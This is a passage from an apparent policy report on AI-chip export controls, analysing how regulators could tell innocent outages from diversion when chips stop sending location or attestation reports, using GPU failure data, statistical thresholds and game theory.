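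These rules apply most clearly when a company is about to do something, such as ship another server or repair an old one. They generally don't require a seller that has finished dealing with a customer to report a silent chip to BIS, a gap that the Chip Security Act's reporting clause could fill. The warning against self-blinding covers information that a company already receives in the ordinary course of business, but it doesn't oblige the company to build a tracking system. Nvidia's requirement could therefore increase Nvidia's own legal exposure, because a company that receives location data from its customers will find it harder to plead ignorance when the data stop.

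BIS already has a timetable for acting when it cannot check a company. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government prevents BIS from completing a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which requires exporters to take extra steps before shipping to it. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which brings much stricter licence requirements. BIS designed the policy for blocked inspections and has not applied it to missing chip reports, but it shows that BIS can impose consequences for a continuing lack of verification without first proving diversion.

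### Can companies actually do this?

The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposal in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

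Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and he acknowledged that Nvidia never put the statement in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later is better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to require its customers to use a location tool that it thought could not work.

The bill's wording also addresses part of the objection, because Commerce has to choose techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect and can choose audits, which need no new technology. The June amendment adds that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware.

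The objection that a mandate is untested is harder to dismiss than the claim that it is infeasible. Nvidia can collect locations from 100,000 GPUs, but that doesn't establish how many honest customers would go silent in a typical month or how many diverted chips the system would catch. Even a technically feasible mandate could produce more reports than BIS could investigate. These unknowns are a good argument for a trial before BIS penalises silence, but a weak argument against collecting reports, which a trial would need.

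Foster told the magazine that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If the licence had to be renewed through the chip's reports, an owner would have much more reason to keep the chip connected.

### Silence under a treaty

A treaty body's main concerns, unlike those of BIS, would include what chips are doing as well as where they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would require countries to keep clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s in declared facilities, where an international technical body could monitor them.

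The draft is much stricter than the Chip Security Act about failed verification. If the body concludes that its methods cannot provide enough assurance that chips are complying, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. Under US export rules, a silent chip can keep computing while BIS and the exporter correspond.

The clause concerns the adequacy of the body's methods, so it doesn't by itself settle what should happen after a single missed report. The body would need its own rule for how many hours of missing data make its methods inadequate. Switching chips off also makes silence ambiguous, because a chip without power sends no reports. The body would expect silence from a compliant site, but it could equally come from a chip that someone had disconnected from monitoring and left running. Distinguishing the two would require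 a person on site or a separate sensor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If a chip went silent but the attached devices kept reporting, the verification body could use those reports to check whether data was still flowing to the chip before accusing anyone.

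A power cut makes the layers less independent because it could silence the chip and the devices around it together. The body would then have to rely on people. It could ask the government concerned for an explanation, compare the answer with what staff at the site reported, and send inspectors if the accounts conflicted.

MIRI's draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place because of a specific suspicion. When a chip goes silent, it is hard to know which place to visit. Inspectors at the declared facility can establish that the chip is gone, but it may be running in an undeclared building. The body would need intelligence or a whistleblower to find that building, and the government would need to let inspectors in before someone could move the chip again.

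## How often honest machines fail to report

When a chip stops reporting, its owner will usually have an ordinary explanation, such as a dead server or a network fault. How far BIS should believe it depends on how often such failures happen at honest sites. No regulator has collected that figure for AI chips. The closest evidence comes from companies that use attestation for their own security, the error logs of GPU clusters, and outages at large online services. None of these operators was reporting to a regulator, so none had a reason to fake a fault, or to repair one quickly to avoid a penalty.

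### Updates that look like tampering

Keylime is an open-source attestation system that IBM runs continuously in its cloud, according to Peters and Almasi (2021). It uses a policy to check the software that each machine starts and runs. In its simplest form, the policy is a list of "golden" hashes of files that nobody has tampered with (Keylime documentation).

In a 2025 case study summarised by Sasaki and colleagues, Ruffin and colleagues tested Keylime and found that honest machines failed attestation after operating-system updates that the policy did not anticipate. This happened because, as Ozga and colleagues noted, hashes alone cannot distinguish an update from tampering. Ruffin and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that an attacker could use to evade detection. Their remedy was to generate the policy dynamically, so that the list of acceptable files keeps up with updates.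 Sasaki and colleagues point out that verification still relies on continuous online monitoring, which is a problem for a site that is often offline.

The case study establishes a cause of failure, but its machines differ too much from GPUs to show how often GPUs would fail. A Linux server runs thousands of files from many suppliers, while an H100's report has 64 measurements of firmware and settings, most of which change only when Nvidia releases an update. Failures of this kind should therefore be rarer among GPUs, but they would affect many GPUs at once. If Nvidia released firmware a day before the reference values reached the verifier, all the GPUs updated that day would fail, while those still on the old firmware would pass.

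*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes tests in which Keylime detected a policy violation in under a second and cut the server off from its neighbours in about three seconds. That speed is valuable against an intruder, but an automatic penalty this fast would also disconnect an honest machine after an unlisted update, before an engineer could look at it.

### What fails in a GPU cluster

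The most detailed public record of hardware faults comes from Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) searched its logs for "critical" errors, meaning those that can interrupt a user's job and take a server out of service until an engineer intervenes.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
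| GPUs | 448 in 106 servers | 608 in 152 servers |
| Period | 895 days to March 2025 | 146 days to March 2025 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Mean time between errors, per server | 154 hours | 292 hours |
| Mean time to restore a failed server | 0.88 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated availability of a server | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

Each H100 server averaged one error every 12 days, but most of these errors need not stop a chip from answering a challenge. Of the 1,821 errors, 1,737 came from the memory management unit, which can raise an error simply because a user's program asked for an invalid address. The program may crash while the chip keeps running. The other 84 errors occurred among 608 chips over almost five months, and some were successive steps in a single failure.

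The availability estimates are also pessimistic, because Cui and colleagues assumed that every critical error took a server out of service. They separately report that GPU downtime took up 5,700 server-hours. The two groups of servers could have run for about 2.8 million hours in total, so they lost 0.2% of that time, around a third of the loss implied by the availability estimates. At a site with 1,000 similar GPUs, GPU faults would keep roughly two out of service at any moment, or seven based on the availability estimates.

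A chip that is out of service may still be able to report. To repair a server, Delta's engineers usually "drain" it, which means they let running jobs finish, accept no new ones and then reboot. On 11 October 2022, the system processor on one A100 stopped responding, and 23 hours passed between the start of the drain and the reboot. The faulty chip probably could not have signed anything in that time. The other three chips in the server could have, until the reboot took all four offline. On 6 November 2024, a memory error put an H100 server out of service for 19 hours. Five days later, the same server had another memory error, which a reboot fixed in two minutes.

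The number of these faults BIS noticed would depend on how often chips had to report. With hourly challenges, many repairs would cause a missed report. If one good answer a day were enough, most repairs would not appear in the record, and only those lasting about a day would come close to causing a lapse. Any alarm threshold therefore has to be based on the reporting interval.

### Judging a particular excuse

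Fault rates for individual components can help BIS assess a specific explanation for a missing report. The A100's system processor, which takes over some work from the driver, failed to respond 3,857 times at Delta, or about once every 25 days per server. Nearly all of these errors either recurred or left the GPU inoperable. The H100s had three such errors, or one per server every 20 years. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better drivers and to closer integration of the GPU with the server's main processor.

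An owner who blames this component for an A100's failure to report is describing a common fault, but the same explanation for fifty H100s would deserve a closer look. BIS would have to be careful with the comparison because the H100 data cover less than five months and Delta's H100s are part of a combined module called the GH200. H100s in ordinary servers have more connections that can work loose.

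BIS would also reject some true explanations if it accepted only a GPU error log as evidence. The whole machine locked up before Nvidia's driver could record an error 27 times among the A100 servers and nine times among the H100 servers. At the H100 rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs in four-chip servers would have about 37 such lockups a year.

The owner may not know the cause either. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied clusters at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and examined GPUs that return wrong answers without raising an error. They write that these hardware faults are frequently indistinguishable from software anomalies. An engineer could honestly tell BIS in the first week that the software was at fault and in the third week that the chip was. A changed story is therefore weaker evidence of lying than it would be if diagnosis were easy.

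Faults also repeat on the same chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Delta, counted 38,905 cases in which a GPU failed to contain a memory error. A single GPU accounted for 99% of them. One error lasted 17 days in May 2022 because nobody was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it. If BIS added up missed reports across a site, one defective chip could make the site look unreliable. Counting the distinct chips that had missed a report would avoid this.

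New clusters fail more often than established ones. While Delta's staff were still testing the system and replacing bad parts, critical errors were about ten times as frequent as in normal operation. An honest owner of a new foreign site would therefore have the most faults to explain in the first months, when BIS would also be watching most closely because the chips had just arrived and the owner had no record of compliance.

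### Chips that never report again

Most chips that stop reporting resume after a reboot. A chip that technicians remove never reports from that site again, so "it broke and we sent it back" is a convenient false explanation for a smuggler. Delta's engineers replaced six GPUs: four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. Delta's A100s ran for a total of 1,098 chip-years and its H100s for 243, so the combined replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

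Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. If replacements occur at random, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.16% to 1% a year. The H100s alone had two replacements, a rate of 0.8%, with a range of 0.1% to 3%. An owner of 1,000 GPUs who reported five permanent failures in a year would be close to Delta's average. One who reported 100 would be far above both ranges, and BIS could reasonably ask to see the broken chips. The rate also matters for random return requests, in which an exporter recalls chips at short notice, because an owner might claim that the chosen chips had already failed.

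Spare chips could account for more long silences than broken ones. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s at once. With repairs taking 2.2 hours, the operator needed 31 extra GPUs, about 5%, to keep the job running 99.9% of the time. Spares that are ready to take over have power and can answer challenges, but spares kept on a shelf are silent for months. An owner who shelves them might have ten or more silent spares for each chip that fails permanently in a year. BIS could let owners register spares as offline in advance and check them by audit.

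### When a whole site goes silent

Independent hardware faults cannot explain a large group of chips that stop reporting together. On Delta's more pessimistic estimate, about seven of 1,000 GPUs would be out at a time. If 400 stopped in the same hour, they would almost certainly have a common cause. The chips could be on a truck to another country, but the site could also have lost power.

Delta's public status page listed eight system-wide outages in the 855 days that the earlier study by Cui and colleagues covers, or about one every three and a half months. Three came from the network, two from the shared file system, two from maintenance, which can include urgent security updates to GPU drivers, and one from power fluctuations caused by a tornado. None came from a GPU fault. Engineers had to restart the system in each case, so its chips would have been unable to report for at least part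 of each outage.

Delta is a well-staffed public facility with liquid cooling, and its single power incident reflects the electricity supply in Illinois. A new cloud company in a country with an unreliable grid might lose power every month. BIS would need outage rates for each region, or ideally each site, before it could judge whether a site had too many outages.

A single fault can disable machines at many sites at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but engineers had to repair many machines by hand, and it took ten days to bring about 99% back. A bad GPU driver or firmware release could likewise suddenly stop chips from reporting across many owners, and recovery could be slow and uneven. Chips still not reporting in the second week would mostly belong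 to owners with few engineers, and a smuggler's chips would be hard to distinguish from them.

Certificates expire on a date known in advance, but companies sometimes fail to renew them in time. Microsoft Teams went down for about three hours on 3 February 2020 because Microsoft had let an authentication certificate expire. If an intermediate certificate in Nvidia's chain expired, every chip that depends on it would start returning invalid reports at the same moment. The chips' owners could not fix this until Nvidia issued a new certificate.

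### Faults on the verifier's side

The verifier needs servers, a network and software of its own. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted cloud services for about 15 hours. A verifier that ran only in that region could have lost contact with every chip on its list, including those working properly.

The verifier's software can fail too. Red Hat's bug report *measured boot log parsing fails* concerns a version of Keylime that could not read the startup log of a virtual machine with secure boot enabled. The machine was not at fault. Keylime failed because the log contained an unexpected combination of names. A record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes a flaw, made public on 5 February 2025, in Keylime's registrar, the component that enrols machines. Stricter type checking prevented a newer registrar from reading entries that an older version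 had stored, so an upgrade by the verifier's staff could lock out machines that had previously enrolled without trouble.

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show which side was at fault. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle's onboard unit requests permission to proceed from roadside equipment. In one run, the vehicle was genuine and passed its check, but the system refused the request because someone had changed a file on the roadside equipment. Anyone reading a log that recorded only "refused" would have blamed the vehicle.

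BIS can most easily recognise a fault on the verifier's side by checking whether different owners' chips stopped reporting at the same time. If chips in Malaysia, Norway and Texas all stop at 14:05, the owners are unlikely to be responsible. A second verifier with a different cloud provider would resolve most of the remaining cases, because an outage at one verifier would leave the other's records intact.

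### Which records could confirm an explanation

A record is more convincing when the owner could not have written it. An owner could edit its own server logs. Delta copies its logs to central storage in real time, so they survive a server failure, but whoever runs the storage could still edit them. A notice from an electricity company or a network provider is harder to fake, and BIS can obtain it without going through the owner.

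Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes storing attestations so that an auditor can check them again later. The scheme records the policies and the link between each security chip and its signing key in a tamper-resistant ledger. If an owner claimed that the verifier had wrongly failed its chips in March, the auditor could test the March evidence against the policy in force that month. A compromised registrar would still undermine every record that relied on a false enrolment, but the ledger would identify which records those were.

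None of this covers periods when the chip sent nothing. Sasaki and colleagues plan to study how a machine could store evidence while offline and keep it continuous through reboots and crashes, without letting anyone reuse old evidence. A GPU that could do this could send its missing reports when it reconnected. The reports would show what state the GPU had been in, but not where it had been, because a server can time a reply only when the chip sends it.

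The table below combines the Delta data with the other incidents. Where it gives no rate, the incidents show only that the cause exists. The last column is an inference about what BIS could ask for.

| Innocent cause | Observed frequency | Duration | Single or clustered | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU fault that a reboot clears | About 0.2% of server time at Delta | Usually an hour or two, sometimes a day | One server, often the same chip repeatedly | Error log, then a good report after the reboot |
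| Server lockup | One per server every 7 to 10 years | Until someone reboots it | One server | Reboot record; the GPU log may be empty |
| GPU replacement | About 0.45% of GPUs a year, from six cases | Permanent | Single | Manufacturer's return record with the serial number |
| Spare without power | No measured rate; one simulation called for 5% extra GPUs | Weeks or months | Small groups | Register entry and a count on site |
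| Power fault | One system-wide outage in 855 days at Delta | No published figure for Delta | Whole site | Electricity company's notice, weather records |
| Network fault | Three system-wide outages in 855 days | No published figure for Delta | Whole site | Network provider's records, reports from neighbouring sites |
| File-system fault or maintenance | Four system-wide outages in 855 days | No published figure for Delta | Whole site | Public status page, advance notice of the work |
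| Legitimate update missing from the verifier's list | No rate for GPUs | Until the list catches up | Every machine with the update | Signed release, then a pass against the new list |
| Faulty software release | No rate; 8.5 million computers in one case | Minutes to more than ten days | Many owners at once | Supplier's notice, matching version numbers |
| Expired certificate | No rate | About three hours in the Teams case | Everyone who relies on it | Expiry date in the certificate |
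| Verifier outage or bug | No rate | About 15 hours in the Amazon case | All owners, or all with one type of machine | Verifier's log, a second verifier's records |

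## Statistics: when a failure should become an alarm

An innocent outage usually ends when someone reboots a server or the power comes back, whereas a diverted chip may never report again. The longer a chip stays silent, therefore, the more likely it is to have been diverted. To calculate that likelihood, BIS needs to know how quickly honest owners restore their chips and how many silent chips smugglers have diverted. BIS could measure repair times from its own records, but the number of diverted chips is largely unknown.

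### What a grace period buys

Suppose, as an illustration, that BIS has a register of a million chips, and that 5,000 honest chips and 500 diverted ones are silent this week. The probability that a silent chip is diverted is then

500 / (500 + 5,000) = 9%.

This is low because honest chips are far more common than diverted ones. Every diverted chip in the example is silent, compared with one honest chip in 200, but the register contains about 2,000 honest chips for each diverted one. Honest chips silenced by faults therefore outnumber diverted chips by ten to one.

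Suppose that honest owners repair nine in ten of the remaining outages each week, while the diverted chips stay silent. The table follows the same 5,500 chips. Chips that fall silent later are tracked separately, with time counted from when each one falls silent.

| Weeks later | Honest chips still silent | Diverted chips still silent | Probability that a silent chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
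| 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 9% |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| 3 | 5 | 500 | 99% |

Each week of silence multiplies the odds of diversion by ten. By Bayes' rule, the multiplier is the probability of silence if the chip has been diverted, divided by the probability of silence if it has not. A diverted chip is certain to be silent a week later, and a chip that has not been diverted has a 10% chance of being silent, so the multiplier is 1 / 0.1.

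A two-week grace period would therefore spare BIS 4,950 pointless investigations, and all 500 diverted chips would still be on the list at the end. But it would also delay enforcement, and in two weeks 500 chips can do 168,000 chip-hours of computing, and a smuggler can resell or hide them. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, in AI Frontiers, lists faster enforcement through early warning as one benefit of location checks. Two weeks is still short by current standards. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues point out in *5G CATS* (2026) that investigators in recent cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. BIS could also write to owners during the grace period, which might speed up honest repairs and make any remaining silence more suspicious.

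Waiting stops helping once the only honest chips still silent are ones that nobody intends to reconnect. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 honest chips are unregistered spares on a shelf. After two weeks, 40 faulty chips and all 1,000 spares are still silent, so the probability of diversion is 32%, and extending the grace period can't raise it above 33%. If the owners had registered the spares as offline, the probability would be 93% after two weeks.

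### Counting misses and keeping score

A grace period would never catch a chip that drops off the network for a day at a time, because the period restarts each time the chip reports. For such a chip, BIS could use a counting test, which flags the chip if it misses more of a set number of reports than a chip in legitimate use plausibly would.

A sequential test instead updates a score after every report and flags the chip as soon as the score crosses a limit. Suppose an honest owner's chip misses 1% of its daily reports, while a chip whose owner keeps disconnecting it to hide something misses 20%. A miss is 20 times as likely from the second chip, so each miss multiplies the score by 20. Each good report multiplies it by 80/99, or about 0.81, so it takes about 14 good reports to cancel one miss. The score starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so an owner can't use a year of good reports to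 offset a later month of misses.

With a limit of 10,000, a chip that goes silent has a score of 20 after one day, then 400, 8,000 and 160,000, so the test flags it on the fourth day. A chip that misses one report in five typically takes three to four weeks to be flagged. An honest chip would cross the limit at most once every 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, so a million honest chips could produce up to 100 false alarms a day.

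### Nine misses in 1,000

Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University propose a specific rule for AI chips. Their design puts a 5G radio inside the GPU's package. A verifier challenges the chip through a private 5G base station at the chip's approved site and times the reply. The main attack they consider is a relay, in which a smuggler moves the chip but sends its traffic back to the approved base station over optical fibre. Each kilometre of fibre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip.

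The verifier sets its time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies meet it. An honest chip therefore fails one round in 1,000 by design, and its chance of failing at least once in 1,000 rounds is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%.

A rule that permanently disabled a chip after one miss would soon disable most honest chips. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied such a rule to 1,000 simulated rounds for each of 20 honest chips, it disabled 11 of them. They propose replacing the permanent lock with short execution leases that the chip can renew, and flagging a chip only if it has missed nine or more of its last 1,000 rounds.

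The number nine comes from the probability that an honest chip will miss that many rounds by chance. If the chip averages one miss per 1,000 rounds and its misses are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in 1,000 rounds is about 0.368 / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For nine misses, this is 0.368 / 362,880, or about one in a million. The chance of nine or more misses is 1.1 in a million.

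The next table applies the same calculation to other thresholds. The last column uses the 0.95% miss rate that Rajaraman and colleagues found for a chip 50 kilometres from its base station.

| Misses needed for a flag | Honest chips flagged, per million | Chance of flagging a chip relayed from 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80,000 | More than 99% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 96% |
| 7 | 82 | 84% |
| 9 | 1 | 61% |

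Raising the threshold from five misses to nine removes nearly all the false alarms, but the chance of failing to detect the nearby relay rises from 4% to 39%. Longer relays are much easier to detect. In the simulated rounds, the nine-miss rule flagged 14 of 20 chips at 50 kilometres and all 20 at 100 kilometres, after a median of 374 rounds. At 300 kilometres and beyond, every reply was late and the rule flagged every chip within nine rounds.

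For a register of a million honest chips, the table implies that about one chip at any moment has nine misses in its last 1,000 rounds. The window moves forward with every round, so that chip keeps changing, and about eight honest chips would newly cross the threshold every 1,000 rounds. With hourly challenges, 1,000 rounds take six weeks, so BIS would get about 70 false alarms a year. With a challenge every minute, it would get about 4,200. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the frequency of challenges to whoever runs the system, so BIS can't yet estimate its workload from their false-alarm rate.

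The false-alarm rate was also calculated rather than measured. No honest chip in the simulation had more than four misses, but Rajaraman and colleagues warn that 20 runs cannot validate a false-alarm rate. With no alarms from 20 chips, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per 1,000 rounds. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million sets of 1,000 rounds without a false alarm. With hourly challenges, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, about as many as Nvidia's software covers, would take more than three years to complete that many.

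### When failures share a cause

If misses are independent, the chance that an honest chip fails nine rounds in a row is 0.001^9, or one in a billion billion billion. But misses during a power cut are not independent. With hourly challenges, a nine-hour outage would flag every chip at the site, assuming the verifier counts unanswered challenges as misses. If each site had one such outage a year, BIS would get a million false alarms a year instead of 70. With a challenge every minute, a nine-minute reboot would be enough to flag a chip.

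In the 5G design, a busy or broken base station is a shared cause of delays, because one station may serve hundreds or thousands of chips. The simulation could not show this effect because it had one chip per base station and no other traffic.

Even a modest tendency for chips to fail together changes how BIS should interpret a count of silent chips. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, each silent 0.2% of the time, so that two are silent on average. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4 chips, and 15 silent chips would be about nine standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between any two chips' failures is 0.1, the variance is about 101 times as large (1 + 999 × 0.1). The standard deviation rises to 14 chips, and 15 silent chips would be less than one standard deviation above the average.

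The grace-period example has the same weakness, because it assumes that honest outages end independently. If a flood had closed one site with 3,000 of the 5,000 honest chips, those 3,000 might all still be silent two weeks later. The probability of diversion would then be 14% instead of 91%.

A better method is to count outages instead of missed rounds. The verifier would treat consecutive misses as one event, judge it by its length, and note which other chips stopped at the same time. It should then track which chips come back. Suppose 10,000 chips stop in a power cut and 9,940 are reporting again two days later. The power cut explains why all of them stopped, but not why 60 still aren't reporting, so BIS could start a separate grace period for those 60 when the power returns.

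### Sites, owners and resellers

Grouping chips can also expose diversion that BIS would miss by checking each chip separately. Suppose a reseller has supplied 50 customers with 100 chips each, and an honest chip has a 0.5% chance per quarter of going silent for more than two weeks. One long silence at a customer means little, since 39% of honest customers would have at least one. But if all 50 customers have one, the reseller's total is 50 when BIS would expect 25. If failures are independent, the chance of a total that high is about seven in a million. This doesn't prove diversion, since the reseller might have sold a faulty batch, but it would give BIS reason to look at the reseller before the customers.

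Known cases support grouping by seller and owner. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an October 2026 indictment alleging that a California business routed more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, mapped pathways that included purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia and the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. Chips in such a network may be at many addresses, so testing each site separately could miss the connection.

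Resellers will be the hardest level to track. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips pass through only a few major distributors, but the resellers below them are numerous, small and spread around the world. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends a new requirement to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would provide the records needed for grouping. It also expects location checks to show which exporters and downstream firms handled smuggled chips. BIS could then give a reseller with confirmed diversions a higher starting probability than one with a clean record.

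The more groups BIS tests, the more false alarms it should expect from coincidence. If it tested 1,000 sites, 200 owners and 100 resellers every week, and each test had a 1% false-alarm rate, it would get an average of 13 false alarms a week even if nobody had broken a rule. To cut that to one a month, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 5,600 per test.

### Repeating a delay measurement

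Repetition also helps when a chip replies but seems to be in the wrong place. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes sending about 20 pings and keeping the fastest, which works if at least one avoids congestion. If each ping has a 30% chance of avoiding congestion, the chance that all 20 hit it is 0.7^20, or 0.08%. If the network is so busy that each ping has only a 10% chance, the chance that all 20 hit congestion rises to 12%. Pings sent seconds apart may also meet the same congestion, so 20 of them may be little more informative than one. This is the statistical reason for comparing readings over hours or days.

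*CPV*, a 2015 paper by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, describes a repeated test for checking an internet user's location. Three servers form a triangle around the place where the user claims to be, and lines from the user to the servers form three more triangles. The areas of these three add up to the area of the first triangle if the user is inside it, and to more if the user is outside. The servers estimate the areas from network delays and accept the claim if a large enough share of the attempts pass.

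For example, suppose an honest user passes a single attempt 80% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time. If the servers relied on one attempt, they would wrongly reject 20% of honest users and wrongly accept 30% of dishonest ones. If they make 20 independent attempts and require 11 passes, those errors fall to 0.3% and 1.7%. In experiments with computers in the United States and Canada, Abdou and colleagues rejected 97% of false claims from more than 200 kilometres away (1,749 of 1,803).

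Repeating a location check cannot make up for its limited precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A chip licensed for Singapore could be across the strait in Malaysia, and even a thousand more pings might not show which country it is in.

Repeating a check and taking the better result lowers the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of a missed detection, because an impostor also gets two chances to match. Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by small manufacturing differences, in case someone extracts a chip's key. In a test with 24 GPUs, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. Because the test used so few chips, the true accuracy with two runs could be as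 low as 98.5%, which would mean 15,000 errors in a million checks.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

The probability at which BIS should act depends on the cost of being wrong. Let F be the cost of acting against an honest chip and M the cost of failing to act against a diverted one. If p is the probability of diversion, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and doing nothing costs p × M. The two are equal when

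p = F / (F + M),

so BIS should act if p is higher than this. If a missed detection costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and BIS should act on a silent chip immediately even though it is probably honest.

That formula applies if BIS must decide now or never. Usually it can wait a week and learn more, so it should compare the false alarms it would avoid by waiting with the harm that the diverted chips would do in the meantime. Let D be the harm from one diverted chip in one week. In the earlier example, waiting for the first week removes 4,500 honest chips from the list, which avoids 4,500 × F but allows 500 × D of harm. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if F is more than one ninth of D. Waiting a second week removes only 450 more honest chips, so F has to be more than 1.1 times D. The threshold rises to 11 times D for the third week and 111 times D for the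 fourth.

The table uses invented costs: $40,000 for a diverted chip that BIS never catches and $1,000 for each week of delay.

| Response | Cost if the chip is honest | Threshold if BIS must decide now or never | Best time if BIS can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the owner | $50 | 0.1% | Immediately |
| Inspection | $2,000 | 4.8% | After two weeks |
| Suspension of the owner's purchases | $20,000 | 33% | After three weeks |

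BIS should therefore set more than one alarm threshold, so that it takes minor steps early and major ones only after a long silence. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) applies the same logic to the small computers that control a car's functions. When one of these computers fails attestation, the system promptly restores that computer's stored firmware, because doing so doesn't interrupt anything. It delays the reboot until the car's main computer determines that it is safe, since restarting a brake controller on the road could cause a crash.

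Grouping also lowers the cost of inspecting each chip. If one $2,000 visit covers 20 silent chips in the same building, the cost per chip falls to $100. At the same 9% probability of diversion, BIS should then send the inspector immediately, unless the building has lost power.

### The unknown share of violators

All these results depend on the example's assumption of 500 diverted chips, which is not based on data. Estimates of smuggling vary widely. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers working for China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year, whereas the estimate Tavenner cites comes to about 225,000 a year for 2024 and 2025. The number of chips on a future register that would be diverted can't be inferred from either figure, since smugglers might prefer unregistered chips.

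In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. The true total is twice the known total if half is hidden, and ten times the known total if 90% is. This fivefold uncertainty would greatly affect how many investigators BIS needs, but would affect the grace period much less. If each week of silence multiplies the odds of a violation by ten, then with one-fifth as many violators, reaching the same probability takes only about five more days.

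BIS could estimate the share of silent chips that were diverted by inspecting a random sample. If it checked 200 silent chips and found 18 diverted, the true share would probably be between 6% and 14%. It would also have to sample chips that report normally, because a smuggler's chips would not be among the silent ones if the smuggler had an extracted key.

The share would change as smugglers responded to the rule. Suppose half of the 500 diverted chips sent one convincing report before the two weeks were up. The list would contain 250 diverted chips and 50 that had not been diverted, so 83% of BIS's alarms would still be correct, but BIS would have missed half of the diverted chips.

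## Game theory: the incentive to fake a lost connection

In that example, half of the smugglers sent one convincing report because they knew BIS's rule. Game theory studies choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. It can help BIS decide what to infer from a silence that may be deliberate, and how often to inspect silent chips so that owners are better off not faking an outage.

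### Silence or a false report

An owner who has diverted a chip can try to send false reports or let the reports stop. A false report that fails its checks leaves evidence, and few honest chips produce the same failure repeatedly. Suppose one honest chip in 100,000 keeps returning a bad signature. On a register of a million chips, that would be ten honest chips. If 500 diverted chips also sent bad signatures, 98% of the chips with bad signatures would be diverted. If the same 500 went silent instead, they would be only 9% of the silent chips, given the 5,000 honest silent chips in the earlier example. The original Chip Security Act would also have required exporters to report spoofing but probably not silence alone, although the later wording narrows this gap.

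Silence hurts the violator too, because it becomes more suspicious every week. A forgery that passed every check would raise no suspicion, so a violator with an extracted key would rather send forged attestations than go silent. Most violators can't do this as long as keys are hard to extract.

### When silence gives the owner away

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who withhold information about their goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

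Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the others average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. This repeats until nobody can benefit from silence.

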